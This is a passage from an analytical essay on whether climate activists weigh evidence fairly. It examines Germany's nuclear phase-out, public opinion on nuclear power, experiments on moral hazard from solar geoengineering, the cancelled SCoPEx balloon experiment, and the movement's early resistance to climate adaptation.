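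Mark Jacobson, an engineer at Stanford, puts the emissions of new reactors at 9 to 37 times those of wind. His figure includes the carbon dioxide that other power stations emit during the years it takes to plan and build a reactor. That is a reasonable way to compare two things a government might build, but it doesn't apply to the decision to close a reactor that is already running.

### Values and perceived risk

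Several Dutch studies examined how people's values relate to their beliefs about nuclear power. De Groot and Steg (2010), in *Morality and Nuclear Energy*, surveyed 123 people and found that those who felt morally obliged to act for or against nuclear power were more willing to do so. The feeling of obligation was related to the risks and benefits they perceived.

In a later study with a colleague, the two psychologists compared people with different values. Those who cared most about their own wealth and status saw more benefits in nuclear power and found it more acceptable, while those who cared most about other people or about nature saw more risks. People with strong values about nature also did not acknowledge that reactors could help limit climate change. Whether reactors can do so is a factual question, so this result comes closer than most to what premise 2 describes. But the researchers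 did not test how participants responded to evidence, and some participants may never have heard that reactors emit so little carbon.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that people who think a technology is very risky usually think it has little benefit, though a technology can be both risky and useful. They attributed this to a general like or dislike of the technology that influences both judgements. When they told students only about the benefits of nuclear power, for instance, the students' estimates of its risks often changed too. A campaigner who first came to hate reactors because of the bomb might therefore overestimate the danger of waste and underestimate the carbon savings, even if she had no wish to fit in with her group. An enthusiast could make the opposite mistakes.

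Opponents and supporters may also agree on many of the facts but care about different ones. *Attitudes to nuclear energy* (1982) studied 600 people who lived within 30 miles of a Dutch nuclear plant and found that supporters and opponents differed markedly in how much importance they attached to its possible consequences.

An American experiment published in 2026 tested whether people respond to what scientists or fellow partisans think. The researchers recruited 901 Democrats and 733 Republicans online and asked each to guess what percentage of one group (scientists, their own party or the opposing party) supported expanding nuclear energy. Participants then saw the actual percentage from an opinion poll for at least five seconds, guessed again and answered questions about nuclear energy and science. The experiment also varied the wording, with some participants reading about "atomic" energy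 instead of "nuclear".

The figure for scientists was 65%. People who saw it raised their estimates by about nine points more than other participants, although conservatives raised theirs less than liberals. People who saw their own party's figure lowered their estimates by about seven points relative to the comparison group. The researchers thought this resembled a backfire, in which a message pushes people away from its content. A simpler explanation is that people had overestimated their own party's support and corrected themselves.

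It is unclear whether the messages improved anyone's opinion of nuclear power. People whose estimates rose more tended to view it more favourably, but when the researchers traced the effect of the scientists' message through those estimates, they found slightly less favourable views. Every participant received a message, so the researchers could not compare them with people who had received none. Using the word "atomic" made no difference to opinions of the technology. The 65% figure is a majority but hardly a consensus, particularly as it came from a 2015 survey of scientists in all fields.

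### Germany's phase-out

Germany is the best-documented case of a country acting on opposition to nuclear power. In 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the industry to close every reactor by about 2022. Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but reversed that decision within months, after the Fukushima accident. The government shut eight of the seventeen reactors almost at once, and the last three closed in April 2023.

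In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2020), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants from 2010 to 2017, then used it to predict each plant's output with and without the closures. On average, Germany lost 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of it, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and most of the rest came from lignite, a particularly dirty kind of coal.

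The extra coal and gas released 36.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. Deaths account for $8.7 billion of this, at $7.9 million each, and carbon dioxide accounts for $1.8 billion, at $50 a tonne. Most of the remainder was the higher cost of generating or importing electricity. In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They still concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures were worth it.

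Other estimates make different assumptions about what replaced the reactors.

| Estimate | Period | Nuclear output lost | Extra CO₂ (million tonnes) | Tonnes per MWh lost | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues | 2011–2017, per year | 53 TWh | 36 | 0.68 | over 1,100 |
| Komanoff | 2021 | 68 TWh | 37–64 | 0.54–0.95 | – |
| Núñez-Mujica and colleagues | 2011 to March 2026, total | 1,100 TWh | 950 | 0.86 | 24,000 |

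Komanoff (2022), in *How Germany's 'No Nukes' Has Meant More Russian Gas (and German CO2)*, gives a range because gas alone or coal alone might have replaced the lost nuclear output. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues assume that coal replaced 98% of the lost output until 2023, a much higher share than Jarvis's team found. They also count every year's output below the 2010 level as a loss. Their carbon dioxide total is therefore probably too high.

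#### Would Germany have built the wind farms anyway?

Defenders of the phase-out reply that German emissions fell while the reactors were closing. Morris (2019), in *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously*, calculates that nuclear output fell by 64.6 TWh between 2010 and 2018, while wind and solar output rose by 91.8 TWh. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks emissions rose, but the relevant comparison is with a Germany that built the same wind farms and closed coal plants instead of reactors.

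Morris calls that comparison "revisionist history", arguing that Germans would have built fewer renewables if the reactors had stayed open. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) also trace the growth of renewables to the phase-out law, noting that wind, solar and biomass output rose from 19 TWh in 2002 to 203 TWh in 2018. Linda Pentz Gunter of the campaign group Beyond Nuclear makes the same case in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Germany’s Nuclear Shutdown Made Its Green Energy Possible*.

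For the closures not to have increased emissions, they would have had to bring about roughly as much renewable electricity as the nuclear electricity they removed. By 2018, about 70% of the growth in wind and solar since 2010 (64.6 of 91.8 TWh) would have had to depend on closing reactors.

That seems too high. In 2010, when Merkel's government planned to run the reactors into the 2030s, it already aimed for renewables to supply at least 30% of electricity by 2020. After Fukushima it raised the target to 35%. Jarvis and colleagues calculate that the difference amounts to about 30 TWh by 2017, which they regard as an upper limit on the closures' effect on renewables. That is little more than half of the nuclear output lost in an average year. Komanoff adds that wind and solar output quadrupled in the United States between 2011 and 2021 without a phase-out, while in Germany it grew by a factor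 of about two and a half. American output started from a lower level relative to the size of the country, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The defence works better for the 2000 decision than for the 2011 closures. Komanoff accepts that revulsion at nuclear power helped create Germany's early subsidies for wind and solar. Those subsidies also helped make solar panels cheap worldwide, a benefit none of the estimates includes. But by 2011 the subsidies were law, and the government could have kept both them and the reactors.

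Another reply is that some of the extra carbon dioxide may have been offset abroad. The European Union capped emissions from power stations, so if German plants bought more permits, other plants could buy fewer. But the cap did not protect anyone from the soot and nitrogen oxides, which caused most of the cost.

Supporters of nuclear power have made mistakes about Germany too. The engineer Jan Emblemsvåg calculated that the country could have saved about €600 billion by keeping its reactors instead of expanding renewables. In *Critical response to the scientific article*, Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues found that he had added €309 billion of subsidies to the €387 billion that owners of wind and solar plants had spent, although the subsidies had paid for much of that spending. They compare this to saying that a student's car costs €500 a month when it costs €300 and her parents cover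 €200 of that.

Activists were only partly responsible for Germany's nuclear phase-out. A conservative chancellor ordered the 2011 closures, and 81% of Germans supported the policy in a 2015 survey. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues describe how coal companies and mining unions had also resisted nuclear power to protect their industry. But the Greens had campaigned for the phase-out since the party was founded, and they still supported the last closures in 2023, when the country was burning extra coal because of the war in Ukraine.

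### Who changed position

The Finnish Greens changed the most. They left the government in 2002, and again in 2014, because it had approved new reactors. At their 2022 conference they voted to support nuclear power, including longer lives for existing reactors and easier licensing for small ones. Climate change was their main reason. Finland had also made more progress than any other country on a permanent store for nuclear waste, which weakened the old objection about waste disposal.

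Individual campaigners have changed their minds about nuclear power for various reasons. The British writer George Monbiot endorsed it days after the Fukushima accident, arguing that a huge earthquake and tsunami had hit an old and badly protected plant and, as far as anyone knew, nobody had received a lethal dose of radiation. Zion Lights, a former spokeswoman for Extinction Rebellion, left the group in 2020 to campaign for reactors. Mark Lynas, once an opponent, co-wrote the 2026 report on Germany. Greta Thunberg took a more limited position in 2022, calling it a mistake for Germany to close working reactors if that meant burning coal.

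From the 1970s to the 1990s, Komanoff was the American movement's leading expert on the rising cost of reactors. He now opposes closing reactors that work, because new wind and solar farms then have to make up for the lost output instead of replacing fossil fuels. He still doesn't want new reactors built, and he applies his argument about cost only to them, where it is relevant.

The large organisations have moved much less. Greenpeace still opposes nuclear power, and in 2023 it sued over the European Union's decision to classify some nuclear investments as sustainable. The same year, the American branch of Friends of the Earth sued to stop California's last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, from running beyond 2025. Friends of the Earth in England had commissioned an independent review of the evidence a decade earlier. Afterwards its campaigners emphasised cost and delay more than radiation,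 but they still opposed new reactors.

In 2024 a Sierra Club committee recommended that the board reaffirm its opposition to nuclear power. The committee called claims that small reactors would solve the technology's old problems "unfounded".

The Sierra Club (2024) published that recommendation after its council of local leaders had asked for stronger opposition. *Club Documents* gives the club's main reasons for opposing nuclear power as the danger of radioactive waste and the worry that relying on nuclear power slows the move to renewables. In practice, the club allows compromise within narrow limits. Its rules let branches ask permission to support, or not oppose, a bill that contains nuclear subsidies if the subsidies are insubstantial (Sierra Club, 2025).

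### What people who call themselves environmentalists think

The organisations may no longer speak for most people who care about the environment. In May 2026 Bisconti Research, a pollster that works for the nuclear industry, asked 1,016 Americans whether they usually thought of themselves as environmentalists. Of the 19% who said "definitely", 85% favoured using nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity, and 49% strongly favoured it (Bisconti 2026, *Environmentalists' Opinions on Nuclear Energy*).

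That group had only about 190 people, so the margin of error is around seven points. A bigger problem is that few of them were probably campaigners, since Trump voters were as likely as Harris voters to call themselves definite environmentalists, and the group had a higher share of men than the general public. People who answer "definitely" to one question may also tend to give emphatic answers to others.

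Independent pollsters, who asked different questions, have found lower support. In the Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), 59% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants, up from 43% in 2020. Among Democrats, support rose 15 points to 52%. Support was 74% among men, compared with 44% among women, which may partly explain Bisconti's result. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), which offered a middle option, 46% of respondents and 42% of Democrats wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53% of respondents would oppose a nuclear plant in their own area.

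Democrats are more concerned about the climate than Republicans, so their change of mind counts against the idea that concern for the climate makes people unwilling to consider nuclear power. It is weaker evidence about committed activists, because none of these pollsters identified the activists among their respondents.

### Cost and build time

Opponents have been right about the cost of new reactors in the West. Utilities expected two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia to cost about $14 billion, but the reactors cost more than $30 billion and started seven years late. Finland's Olkiluoto 3, begun in 2005 and due in 2009, did not enter regular service until 2023. France's Flamanville 3 took seventeen years to reach the grid. Jacobson calculates that a new nuclear plant costs 2.3 to 7.4 times as much per unit of electricity as wind or large solar farms and takes 5 to 17 years longer to plan and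 build.

Supporters respond that a unit of electricity on a windless night is worth more than one on a sunny afternoon, and that a grid relying on wind and sun needs storage or backup. They also blame some of the delays on lawsuits and changing safety rules, for which activists were partly responsible. Both points have some merit, but a campaigner with a fixed sum to spend on cutting emissions still has good evidence for preferring wind farms to reactors. In this respect, many opponents made better predictions than the industry did.

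### Which objections were closed to evidence

The fourfold test distinguishes opponents who reject a finding, refuse a trade-off, weigh the facts differently or distrust the source. Someone who thinks it is wrong to leave dangerous waste to later generations is refusing a trade-off, and no study of reactor safety could refute her. People who would rather not live near a reactor may be weighing the facts differently, caring more about a rare disaster than about a small cut in carbon emissions.

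Environmentalists' distrust of claims about nuclear power is partly justified. After Hamm-Uentrop, Germans had reason to doubt what plant operators told them. But the low estimates of deaths from radiation come largely from UN scientists, and the emissions figures come partly from the climate panel that environmentalists cite on warming.

Some opponents did reject the evidence. The Australian doctor Helen Caldicott, one of the world's best-known anti-nuclear campaigners, cited a book's estimate that Chernobyl had killed nearly a million people. The book blamed the accident for general rises in the death rate, including deaths from diseases with no known link to radiation. When Monbiot checked her sources in 2011, he concluded that the anti-nuclear movement had misled the public. Campaigners who insist that closing German reactors did not increase emissions also have a weak case, although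 their claim depends on what would have happened otherwise, which is harder to settle than a death toll.

The Sierra Club's record can be checked against the club's own standards. Its 1974 policy opposed new reactors "pending" better regulation, less wasteful use of energy and solutions to the problems of safety, waste and weapons. Read literally, this opposition was conditional, so new evidence could change it. The club could fairly argue that its conditions remain unmet, since the United States still has no permanent store for spent fuel. But it has more recently described its opposition as unequivocal, which leaves no room for conditions.

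None of this shows that commitment caused the errors, since researchers have not checked whether the most committed opponents were the slowest to change their minds. Organisations may also stay opposed because their donors expect it, or because staff who change their minds leave.

Opposition to working reactors is the most revealing case, because objections about cost and build time mostly don't apply to them. Komanoff opposes new reactors and wants to keep the old ones, which is what those objections imply. An organisation that cites the cost of new reactors but also wants to close working ones while coal or gas plants are still running needs another reason for closing them. Diablo Canyon's opponents have one, since the plant is near several earthquake faults. In Germany in 2011, the reason was mostly fear of an accident like Fukushima, even though the German sites were inland and no tsunami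 could reach them.

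## Climate activists on geoengineering and adaptation

Geoengineering includes carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air, and solar geoengineering, which would reflect some sunlight back into space. Solar geoengineering is far more divisive, but it is a less clear test of premise 2 than nuclear power. Nobody has used it on a large scale, so opponents have no record of deaths or emissions to accept or ignore.

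### What each could and could not do

Carbon removal deals with the cause of warming, since each tonne of carbon dioxide removed and kept out of the air cancels a tonne of emissions. But it is hard to remove enough. People emit about 40 billion tonnes a year and remove about 2 billion, almost entirely by planting and managing forests. Forests need land and can burn down. Machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air cost hundreds of dollars per tonne and use a lot of energy.

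Solar geoengineering would cool the planet without removing any carbon dioxide. In the best-studied version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines similarly cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. To keep the planet 1°C cooler, aircraft would have to release roughly as much sulphur dioxide each year as Pinatubo did in 1991, according to *Solar radiation modification*, an October 2025 briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences.

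The Royal Society considers the evidence robust that a globally coordinated programme would lower average temperatures and so reduce sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall. But the oceans would keep getting more acidic, because the carbon dioxide would still be in the atmosphere. Average rainfall would fall by more than if countries had achieved the same cooling by cutting emissions. Sulphur particles would also damage the ozone layer to some extent. Some regions might have worse weather than they would without the programme, and climate models can't yet predict which. The United Nations (2025) warned that a programme might cool one region while causing floods or drought in another, which could lead to serious international tension.

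The particles fall out of the stratosphere within about a year, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If they stopped, the climate would return almost to its natural course in one to two decades. Suppose the particles had been hiding 1°C of warming. The world would then warm by

1°C ÷ (1 to 2 decades) = 0.5 to 1°C per decade,

compared with about a quarter of a degree per decade today. Many species could not adapt that fast. Supporters reply that several countries could keep spare aircraft, so that a war or an accident would cause only a short pause. They would have to keep them for a long time, though. Even a programme meant only to hold warming at 1.5°C while countries cut emissions might last more than a century, according to the Royal Society.

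### Four objections

Opponents of solar geoengineering give four main reasons. For each, the table separates the factual claim, which could change with new evidence, from the value judgement that would remain.

| Objection | Factual claim | Relevant evidence | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with nature | Meddling with complex systems usually backfires | The record of earlier interventions | Nobody has the right to control the climate |
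| Moral hazard | A stopgap would slow the effort to cut emissions | Experiments, and what governments do | How much delay would be too much |
| Governance and consent | Countries could not agree how much to cool, or one would act alone | Simulated negotiations, estimates of who could afford it | Nobody should act without the consent of those affected |
| Physical side effects | Drought, ozone loss, sudden warming | Climate models, volcanoes, field experiments | How much risk is worth taking |

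The evidence on governance is mixed. A Harvard researcher concluded that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the global temperature, according to the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), which should reassure people who fear that a billionaire with a fleet of aircraft could do so. But in simulated negotiations described in ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), politics, strategic competition and national sovereignty tended to matter more than the climate, and participants often overlooked the scientific experts. ARIA, a British government agency that funds geoengineering research, had little reason to exaggerate the problem. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) similarly found that governments and companies increasingly seem to want these technologies for a strategic edge. Opponents therefore have reasonable evidence for doubting that countries could manage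 the global temperature fairly.

Psychologists have studied the feeling that geoengineering tampers with nature. In 2019 Kimberly Wolske and colleagues asked 980 Americans about three kinds of carbon removal: planting forests, burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, and filtering the air with machines. Respondents thought planting forests tampered with nature the least, and they supported it the most. In a British experiment, people were more likely to support geoengineering after reading a description that compared it to natural processes. The comparison contained no information about whether the technology would work, so their first impression of it as unnatural presumably affected their opinion of its merits. However, the participants in both studies were members of the public, most of whom had barely heard of the technologies.

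An activist could treat the natural climate as a sacred value and condemn any deliberate interference with it. She would have to explain why cooling the planet on purpose is worse than continuing to heat it as a side effect of burning coal. Without denying any scientific finding, she might answer that intention matters, or that the people who caused the warming shouldn't trust themselves to experiment with the climate again.

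### Does geoengineering weaken support for cutting emissions?

Moral hazard is a term from insurance. Someone with fire insurance may take less care to prevent a fire, since the insurer will pay for most of the damage. Many campaigners fear that the promise of solar geoengineering would similarly make people less willing to give up fossil fuels. The climate scientist Jessica Wan told O'Callaghan (*'It's extremely controversial'*, 2026) that the subject was long taboo and that people typically saw it as a way to deter efforts to cut emissions.

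Climate activists had some reason to worry that geoengineering would be used as an argument against cutting emissions. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, recommended geoengineering as an alternative to a bill that would have capped emissions.

Moral hazard would have to be large to cancel out the cooling. If geoengineering cools the planet by *s* degrees, slower emissions cuts add *m* degrees, and there is a probability *q* that the programme stops early, then the expected change in temperature is

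m − (1 − q)s.

If *s* is 0.5°C and *q* is 20%, the expected change is a cooling as long as *m* is below 0.4°C. But in the worst case, the programme would stop and the world would have both the extra warming and a sudden rise in temperature. The extra carbon dioxide would remain in the air for centuries.

#### Experiments with the public

The best evidence for moral hazard comes from Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*. They found that describing geoengineering very optimistically, and suggesting that people wouldn't have to do much more about climate change, lowered support for cutting emissions among both conservative and other Americans. A more moderate description had no such effect.

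In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) measured what people do as well as what they say. They told 2,284 Americans that the study was about current topics. Everyone read a text on abortion, a text on gene editing, and a third text on either solar geoengineering, ordinary ways to cut emissions, or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts and could give the money to a charity. They could also click on a petition, and they answered questions about a carbon tax and their own plans.

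| | Read about geoengineering | Read about cutting emissions | Read about racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to a climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1–5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1–5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect on any of these. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also used a test designed to show that an effect is negligible, and concluded that the text had changed the share of donors by less than five percentage points. But five points is a large change when only about 15% of people donated. Given their estimate and its margin of error, a fall of up to about three points, or nearly a fifth of the donors, is still plausible, so the experiment rules out a large moral hazard but not a modest one.

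*Balanced messaging about solar geoengineering does not reduce average support for emissions reductions* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,509 Americans. Some read about solar geoengineering and its risks, some about the need to cut emissions, some about both and some about neither. The researchers then measured support for eight policies, including a carbon tax and tighter fuel standards. All the estimated effects on support were positive, but the largest was only 0.05 standard deviations and none was significant. People who had read about geoengineering were less confident that technology could solve the problem without large emissions cuts (by 0.14 standard deviations), perhaps because spraying sulphur into the sky sounded desperate. Among liberals, who are more likely to resemble climate activists, the estimated effect on policy support was slightly negative,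 but this could easily have been due to chance.

*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, by Merk and Wagner, used a much larger sample of about 340,000 Facebook users. The researchers paid for advertisements on behalf of a large American environmental group and counted how many people liked its page or signed up for its newsletter. Balanced advertisements about geoengineering did about as well as similar ones about clean technology. In a target audience that resembled the group's keenest supporters, the geoengineering version drew slightly fewer likes in all four wordings tested (2.4% against 3.3% in the largest difference), although no difference was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, geoengineering probably put these people off rather than made them complacent. A like is also a very weak sign of commitment.

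In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022), 120 students played a game for money in groups of three. In each of 15 rounds, each student received 100 units of currency and decided how many to invest in preventing a disaster that would cost the whole group. From the sixth round, some groups could also use free but imperfect geoengineering after investing. The player who wanted the most geoengineering set the level for everyone, even if it was too much for the others. Students with this option invested an average of 41 units in prevention, compared with 33 for students without it.

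Students probably invested more so that nobody in their group would need to use much geoengineering. Their worry was justified, since groups used about 25% more of it than was best for them. The result depends on rules that made excessive cooling costly, and real governments may not weigh those costs as carefully.

#### Politicians and companies

These experiments are fairly good evidence that ordinary people won't stop caring about emissions once they hear about geoengineering. But activists also worry about powerful people, who would find a cheap stopgap convenient, and experiments on students or Facebook users can't settle whether that worry is justified. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* acknowledges that powerful actors might treat geoengineering as a reason to cut emissions more slowly.

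*The Geoengineering Put* (2026) models how governments and investors would respond to incentives if governments started geoengineering once the carbon in the air passed a known threshold. If everyone is sure that the programme will continue, it lowers the carbon tax at first, which helps fossil fuels and discourages research into green energy and carbon removal. The effect on removal research lasts until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, far above today's level of about 430. When the model includes a risk that the programme will stop, geoengineering encourages removal research instead, and the damage from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide can be greater than it would be without geoengineering.

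The model therefore supports the activists' fear mainly where investors ignore the risk of termination. It assumes that countries set carbon taxes at the level economists recommend, but most set theirs far lower, so it is little help in predicting how actual politicians would behave. An activist can accept the experiments' findings about the public and still worry about oil companies without ignoring evidence.

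### Does it change how people judge climate science?

Dan Kahan thought that geoengineering might help with climate politics by making climate science more acceptable to people who dislike regulation. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* describes how he, Jenkins-Smith and other colleagues tested this on about 3,000 people in the United States and England.

Each participant first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for tighter limits on emissions. In another, they called for investment in geoengineering. The third was about a town's rules for property developers. Everyone then read a report, based on real studies, stating that carbon dioxide would stay in the air longer than scientists had thought and that catastrophe was likely even with strict limits on emissions.

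People who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than those who read about property developers, by 0.13 standard deviations, which is further evidence against moral hazard among the public. Hierarchical individualists, who tend to dislike regulation, rated the scientific report 0.17 standard deviations more valid if they had read about geoengineering rather than emissions limits. Egalitarian communitarians, who worry more about the climate, rated it 0.20 standard deviations less valid.

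The two groups moved closer together, but slightly more than half of the movement came from concerned people giving less credit to sound research. Kahan and colleagues regard this as progress because they wanted to reduce hostility between the groups, not to push everyone towards one answer, but someone whose goal is for people to believe good science may disagree.

This result may not support premise 2, even though concerned people seem to have doubted the science when they disliked the proposed remedy. The groups were about as divided after reading about geoengineering as after reading about property developers, and in the United States the story about emissions limits divided them more. So the concerned readers may have given the report too much credit after a story they liked, instead of too little after one they disliked.

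They may also have had good reason to be suspicious. Skuce (2015) objected in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* that the study, which Kahan and colleagues published as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015), rested on a wrong premise. In the experiment's news story, scientists called geoengineering a more effective alternative to stricter emissions limits, but most scientists who study it call it a supplement at best. A well-informed reader would have been right to wonder about those scientists, although the story made clear that they had not written the report.

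### SCoPEx

Campaigners have stopped several outdoor experiments. In 2011 British scientists postponed a test that would have sprayed only water from a hose attached to a helium balloon. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* attributes the postponement to political resistance based on the moral hazard argument. The scientists later cancelled the test.

The best-known case is the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), which the Harvard scientists Frank Keutsch and David Keith developed. They planned to send a balloon about 20 kilometres up, release at most about two kilograms of a mineral such as chalk, and measure how the particles spread and reacted with the air. Climate models rely on assumptions about these processes, so the measurements could have improved estimates of how the particles would affect ozone.

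In 2021 the team planned a first flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people of northern Europe, asked the project's advisers in a February letter to cancel it. Greenpeace Sweden, Friends of the Earth Sweden and the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation also signed the letter. They objected that the project had arranged a flight over Saami land without consulting the Saami, and that the technology carried catastrophic risks and could undermine efforts to cut emissions. The advisers recommended a delay so that the team could consult the public, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard announced in March 2024 that the researchers had given up the experiment.

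The letter's signatories objected mainly to the lack of consent and to where the research might lead. The complaint about consent was fair, since the team had not spoken to the Saami before choosing the site, and a study of particles could not have addressed it. If the signatories had based their objection on a fear of pollution from the balloon, they would clearly have been rejecting the evidence. According to the Royal Society, small field experiments pose extremely low environmental risks, and a flight that released nothing would have posed even lower risks.

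The opponents also treated an empty balloon much as they might have treated a real programme, which resembles the quantity insensitivity of protected values. People worried about a slippery slope would behave the same way, though. Nobody seems to have asked the groups whether they would have accepted the same flight for ordinary ozone research. If they would have, they were objecting to its purpose rather than following a rule against interfering with the sky.

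### Research and use

People can support research on solar geoengineering and still oppose using it. *Not Yet Partisan* (Policy & Politics, 2026) surveyed 3,210 American adults and found moderate support for laboratory research, less for field trials or emergency use, and very little for immediate use.

Some environmental organisations also support research on solar geoengineering but oppose its use. In 2010 the Environmental Defense Fund, a large American group, helped to found an initiative that later paid scientists in developing countries to study solar geoengineering. In 2024 the Fund announced plans to fund more research itself, while still opposing its use. These organisations belong to the same movement as the groups that opposed SCoPEx, so a commitment to protecting the climate does not by itself make people reject research.

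A 2022 open letter calling for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, signed by hundreds of researchers, asks governments not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or use it. The agreement would still permit general research on the climate and the atmosphere. The letter argues that existing institutions could not control geoengineering fairly, that hopes for it weaken the case for cutting emissions, and that its risks can never be fully known.

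The argument about risks is the weakest. Nobody can fully know the risks of continued warming either, so the same argument could count against doing without geoengineering. The argument about institutions is stronger. If it is right, most physical research, such as measuring how particles behave in the stratosphere, would not help, because no government could be trusted with the results.

In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) takes the opposite view. Gruener complains that after six decades of papers, nobody can say whether the world could ever use the technology responsibly or should rule it out. The plan sets out 45 research activities intended to lead to a decision. An opponent who worries mainly about drought or ozone loss has good reason to want the research, since it might prove her right. But even a well-run programme would leave large gaps. According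 to the Royal Society, confidently detecting the effect on surface temperatures might take decades of actual use, and detecting the effect on particular regions would take longer.

Consent also depends on who speaks for the people most at risk. African environment ministers called for a non-use agreement on geoengineering in 2023. But a survey researcher told Peace Magazine's *How People View Geoengineering* that respondents in the global South worried more than others about the risks, including moral hazard, and still supported the technologies because they saw climate change as worse. Neither a ministers' statement nor a survey amounts to consent, but campaigners who say poorer countries oppose geoengineering ought to mention both.

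#### The position in 2025 and 2026

Funders have started to put money into geoengineering. ARIA announced £56.8 million for 21 projects in May 2025, several of them with small outdoor experiments. In October 2025 the Israeli-American company Stardust Solutions raised $60 million to develop its own technology, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A year later, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on intervening in the climate (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). The organisers' main reason was that countries are now very unlikely to keep warming below 1.5°C.

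One of the opponents' predictions looks more plausible when a private company is involved, because a company with investors to repay benefits if governments use what it develops. But if public bodies stay out of research, companies may end up with most of the expertise. Opponents who want to ban both public and private research have a consistent answer to this, though it depends on getting the ban enacted.

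Climate activists had little to do with the geoengineering bans that have passed in the United States. Tennessee's Republican legislature passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Some supporters of these laws believed that aircraft were already spraying chemicals to control the weather. Buck, Shah and colleagues (2025) note in *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* that such speculation was growing on social media as private research funding increased. Environmentalists who want a ban have quite different reasons, which don't depend on false beliefs.

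Scientists also remain divided about geoengineering. Gilbert (2026), in *Tech bros will tell you that geoengineering will save us, it won’t*, argues that governments should put proven solutions ahead of complex, untested ones. These priorities are sensible, but they leave open what to do if the proven solutions come too slowly.

### Adaptation as an earlier case

Adaptation means adjusting to a warmer climate, for example by building sea walls, planting crops that tolerate drought or warning people about heatwaves. For years the word was almost taboo among climate campaigners, who saw adaptation as an admission of defeat, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*. In 1992 Al Gore, then a US senator, called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". By 2008 he had changed his mind. He told *The Economist* that he used to think adaptation would take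 away from prevention efforts, but that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help.

Gore's early objection was thus another version of moral hazard, and the available evidence does not support its factual claim. In a 2015 study of Americans by Amanda Carrico and colleagues, reading about adaptation did not reduce support for cutting emissions. Governments also did not abandon emissions targets once they began to take adaptation seriously, since nearly all of them adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. But other pressures were also influencing governments by then, so their record is only weak evidence.

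Adaptation can save many lives. After a heatwave killed about 15,000 people in France in 2003, the government introduced warnings and checks on vulnerable people. A severe heatwave in 2006 caused about 2,000 extra deaths, compared with the 6,400 or so that researchers had expected from the temperatures alone. In Bangladesh, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in 1970, before the country had a good network of warnings and shelters. Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed about 4,000 in 2007.

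The harm done by the climate movement's attitude toward adaptation is much harder to estimate. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that developing countries will need at least $310 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, about twelve times the $26 billion of public money they received from abroad in 2023. But rich governments had their own reasons to give little. Paying for adaptation could look like admitting liability for the damage, and a sea wall in Bangladesh does little for their own voters. Campaigners in poor countries had been asking for the money since the 1990s, so the movement was never united against it. Bangladesh built most of its shelters while adaptation was unpopular among Western activists.

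At most, activists probably kept adaptation off the agenda of some Western organisations and politicians for ten or fifteen years. Even a small effect on budgets over that time could have led to deaths, but nobody seems to have estimated how many.

Gore's change of mind about adaptation is a poor guide to whether activists should change theirs about solar geoengineering. The moral hazard argument failed for adaptation, and experiments on the public have mostly not supported it for geoengineering. But the objections that geoengineering lacks the world's consent and that stopping it could cause sudden warming never applied to adaptation. A town can build a sea wall without asking the rest of the world, and if it stops maintaining the wall, other countries are no worse off.

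## Climate activists and the cost of cutting emissions

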